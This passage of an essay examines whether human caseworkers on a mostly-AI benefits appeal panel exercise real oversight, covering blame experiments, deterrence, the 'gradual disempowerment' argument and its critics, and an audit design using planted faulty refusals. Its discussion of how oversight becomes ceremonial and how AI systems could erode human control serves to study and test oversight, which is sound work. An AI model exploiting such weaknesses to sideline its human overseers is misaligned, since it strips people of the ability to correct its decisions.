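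Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments give a better indication. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four studies to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with a loan. Participants weren't told which member caused it. On a 100-point scale, they held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human themselves. They apparently did so because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

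Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied where people put blame when the law doesn't let them put it on an AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again among the victim, the person who used the AI and the company that ran it. Where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

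On the benefits panel, the claimant could therefore get part of the blame, perhaps for not pointing out that the payslip wasn't hers.

The evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. None of these experiments included a human who had objected and been outvoted. A published record of the caseworker's objection might protect her, especially if the agency released it soon after the mistake came to light, since Elish thinks blame tends to settle on the operator in the first days after an accident.

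A caseworker who expects blame may check more carefully, or may object to everything she can't verify. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* suggests that an institution can't count on people to shift responsibility to the right party on their own. An AI system left some participants a choice of six actions and others four, two or only one. Those with fewer choices held the AI system and its developer no more responsible than those with more choices did.

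### What a seat can do without winning votes

Defenders of required seats reply that counting changed decisions misses some of the seats' value, such as the deterrent effect on engineers who know that a person will read a system's decisions. Outnumbered judges in Washington seem to have had a similar effect on their colleagues without casting a deciding vote.

Deterrence requires some risk of being caught, so it can't explain the value of caseworkers who never catch anything. The agency could test for deterrence by adding caseworkers at some offices a year before others and comparing how often the AI members' initial votes were wrong. Fewer wrong initial votes at the offices with caseworkers would be a benefit that counting objections would miss.

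A member who loses every vote can still inform people outside the panel. The caseworker learns that the panel trusts the payroll database too much, which an outsider could hardly work out from individual decision letters. She can tell an ombudsman, a court or the legislature if her contract doesn't forbid it and she can afford to lose her job. A legal right to report would therefore greatly increase this benefit.

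A human seat may also keep someone legally accountable. The Delaware and Argentine drafts show that governments want a person or company to hold responsible when AI systems run a business. But a claimant can already sue the benefits agency. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault in certain discrimination cases between the developers of an automated decision system and the organisations that use it. That puts liability on those who can change the system. The caseworker may be more useful in court as a witness who can explain what the panel considered and ignored.

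Keeping people on the panel might preserve the ability to take decisions back from AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials apply rules with some discretion, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems gradually take over this work, governments will have less reason to serve people's interests, even if each system does what its designers asked.

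This argument applies only when the institution needs the human. The benefits panel can reach five votes without either caseworker, so it could still decide if both refused. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that oversight boards could remain in place while struggling to exercise real control. They expect rules that limit AI influence, including required human oversight, to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more efficiency a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

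Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the broader argument. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that such a gradual loss of influence seemed implausible to him if developers could make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions at little extra cost, because people could then use their own AI systems to understand what was happening and defend their interests. If he is right, an AI adviser working for the claimant might protect her better than a caseworker's seat. But she would need access to one, and the panel would have to listen to it.

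Taking decisions back also requires enough people to do the work. Suppose the panel hears 100 appeals a week, and a caseworker without AI help needs two hours for each. In a 35-hour week, the two caseworkers could decide 35 appeals, and the backlog would grow by 65 every week. The agency would need trained staff in reserve, with regular practice to keep their skills.

### Signs of a working seat

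Outsiders can look for several signs that a seat has a real effect, though an agency could fake most of them one at a time.

Time is the easiest thing to check. At 100 appeals a week, a caseworker has about 20 minutes for each. If the agency doubled the number of appeals and hired nobody, she would have about 10, regardless of its rules. Too little time makes scrutiny unlikely, though having enough doesn't prove that she used it well.

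It also helps to have caseworkers record a decision before they see the AI members' views. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used an algorithm's advice. The record also helps auditors detect deference. Suppose the caseworkers first object to 30 refusals and then vote to uphold 29 of them. They may have heard good arguments or given in, and an auditor could tell which by checking how many of the 29 refusals were correct.

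Written reasons are informative when they add something to the AI members' summary. If a caseworker cites a date of birth that appears only on a payslip, she must have opened the payslip, whereas copying the summary shows only that she received it. Requiring a set number of new facts would be a mistake, since she could meet the quota with trivial ones.

The most direct sign that a caseworker has real influence is that decisions change after she objects. This is easier to measure with AI members than with human colleagues, because the agency can run the same appeal with and without her objection. If the AI members overturn the refusal only when they see the objection, it probably changed the decision. The comparison works best over many appeals, since an AI system may answer differently from one run to the next.

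The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether oversight is real. Green notes that European regulators, in their guidance, treat very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign that the human has no real role. But a target for disagreement would reward people for overriding good decisions, which Green found they already do often.

*Institutionalized Organizations* suggests that organisations with largely ceremonial structures avoid close evaluation because it could expose the gap between their structure and their work. So if an agency praises its human members but won't let anyone test them, outsiders have a reason to be suspicious.

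### A year without dissent

Suppose two panels each uphold 1,000 refusals in a year, and no caseworker on either panel dissents. On the first panel, the engineers expected the caseworkers to check, so they corrected nearly every fault in advance. On the second, 50 refusals were wrong, and the caseworkers voted with the AI members out of habit. The two voting records are identical, so they can't show whether the caseworkers deterred faults or just deferred to the AI members.

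A third panel might also have a dissent rate of zero because its members settle disagreements before they vote, as many German supervisory boards do, so the rate alone proves nothing.

The dissent record is more informative if the agency also knows how often caseworkers object by mistake. A caseworker who wrongly objects to 1% of sound refusals should dissent about 10 times in 1,000 cases, even if every refusal is correct. If she never dissented in a year, she would probably be keeping her doubts to herself or resolving them before the vote. The surest way to tell the panels apart is to give them refusals known to be wrong.

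### An audit with 40 planted faults

An outside auditor runs the test with invented files described earlier, using 40 faulty refusals. The auditor first gives the files to the seven AI members alone and keeps only those where they uphold the refusal, so that most of the credit for any refusals the full panel stops can go to the caseworkers. The full panel then receives the files over several months.

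The panel stops 6 of the 40 faults (15%). The caseworkers' private notes show that they spotted 20 (50%) and raised 12 of those (60%). They changed the decision in 6 of the 12 cases they raised (50%). These last three percentages are the rates in the earlier formula.

With only 40 files, luck has a large effect on the result. A standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is Wilson's formula:

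(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of files (40) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 7% to 29%. If 20 of every 1,000 real refusals are wrong and the caseworkers catch them at the same rate, they would stop between one and six of those 20.

Whether that makes the seats a formality depends on a standard that the agency should set before the audit. If the agency had promised that the panel would stop half of such faults, the panel has clearly failed, but if it had promised 20%, the audit can't show whether the panel met the standard. Even if the panel had stopped none of the 40, that would not prove the seats useless, because a panel that stops 7% of such faults on average would still miss all 40 about one time in 20.

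The auditor also needs sound files to measure false objections. Suppose the auditor adds 40 sound refusals and the panel wrongly stops 2. The panel has then stopped 8 of 80 files, 6 of them faulty. Picking 8 of those files at random would turn up at least 6 faulty ones about 13% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the caseworkers can tell good refusals from bad ones.

More files would make the estimate more precise. If the panel stopped 60 of 400 planted faults, the catch rate would still be 15%, but the interval would be 12% to 19%. One panel might need years to review that many, because planting them faster could teach the caseworkers to recognise the tests. Several agencies with similar panels could pool their results, as long as they also published each panel's figures, so that a good average didn't hide a panel that never stopped anything.
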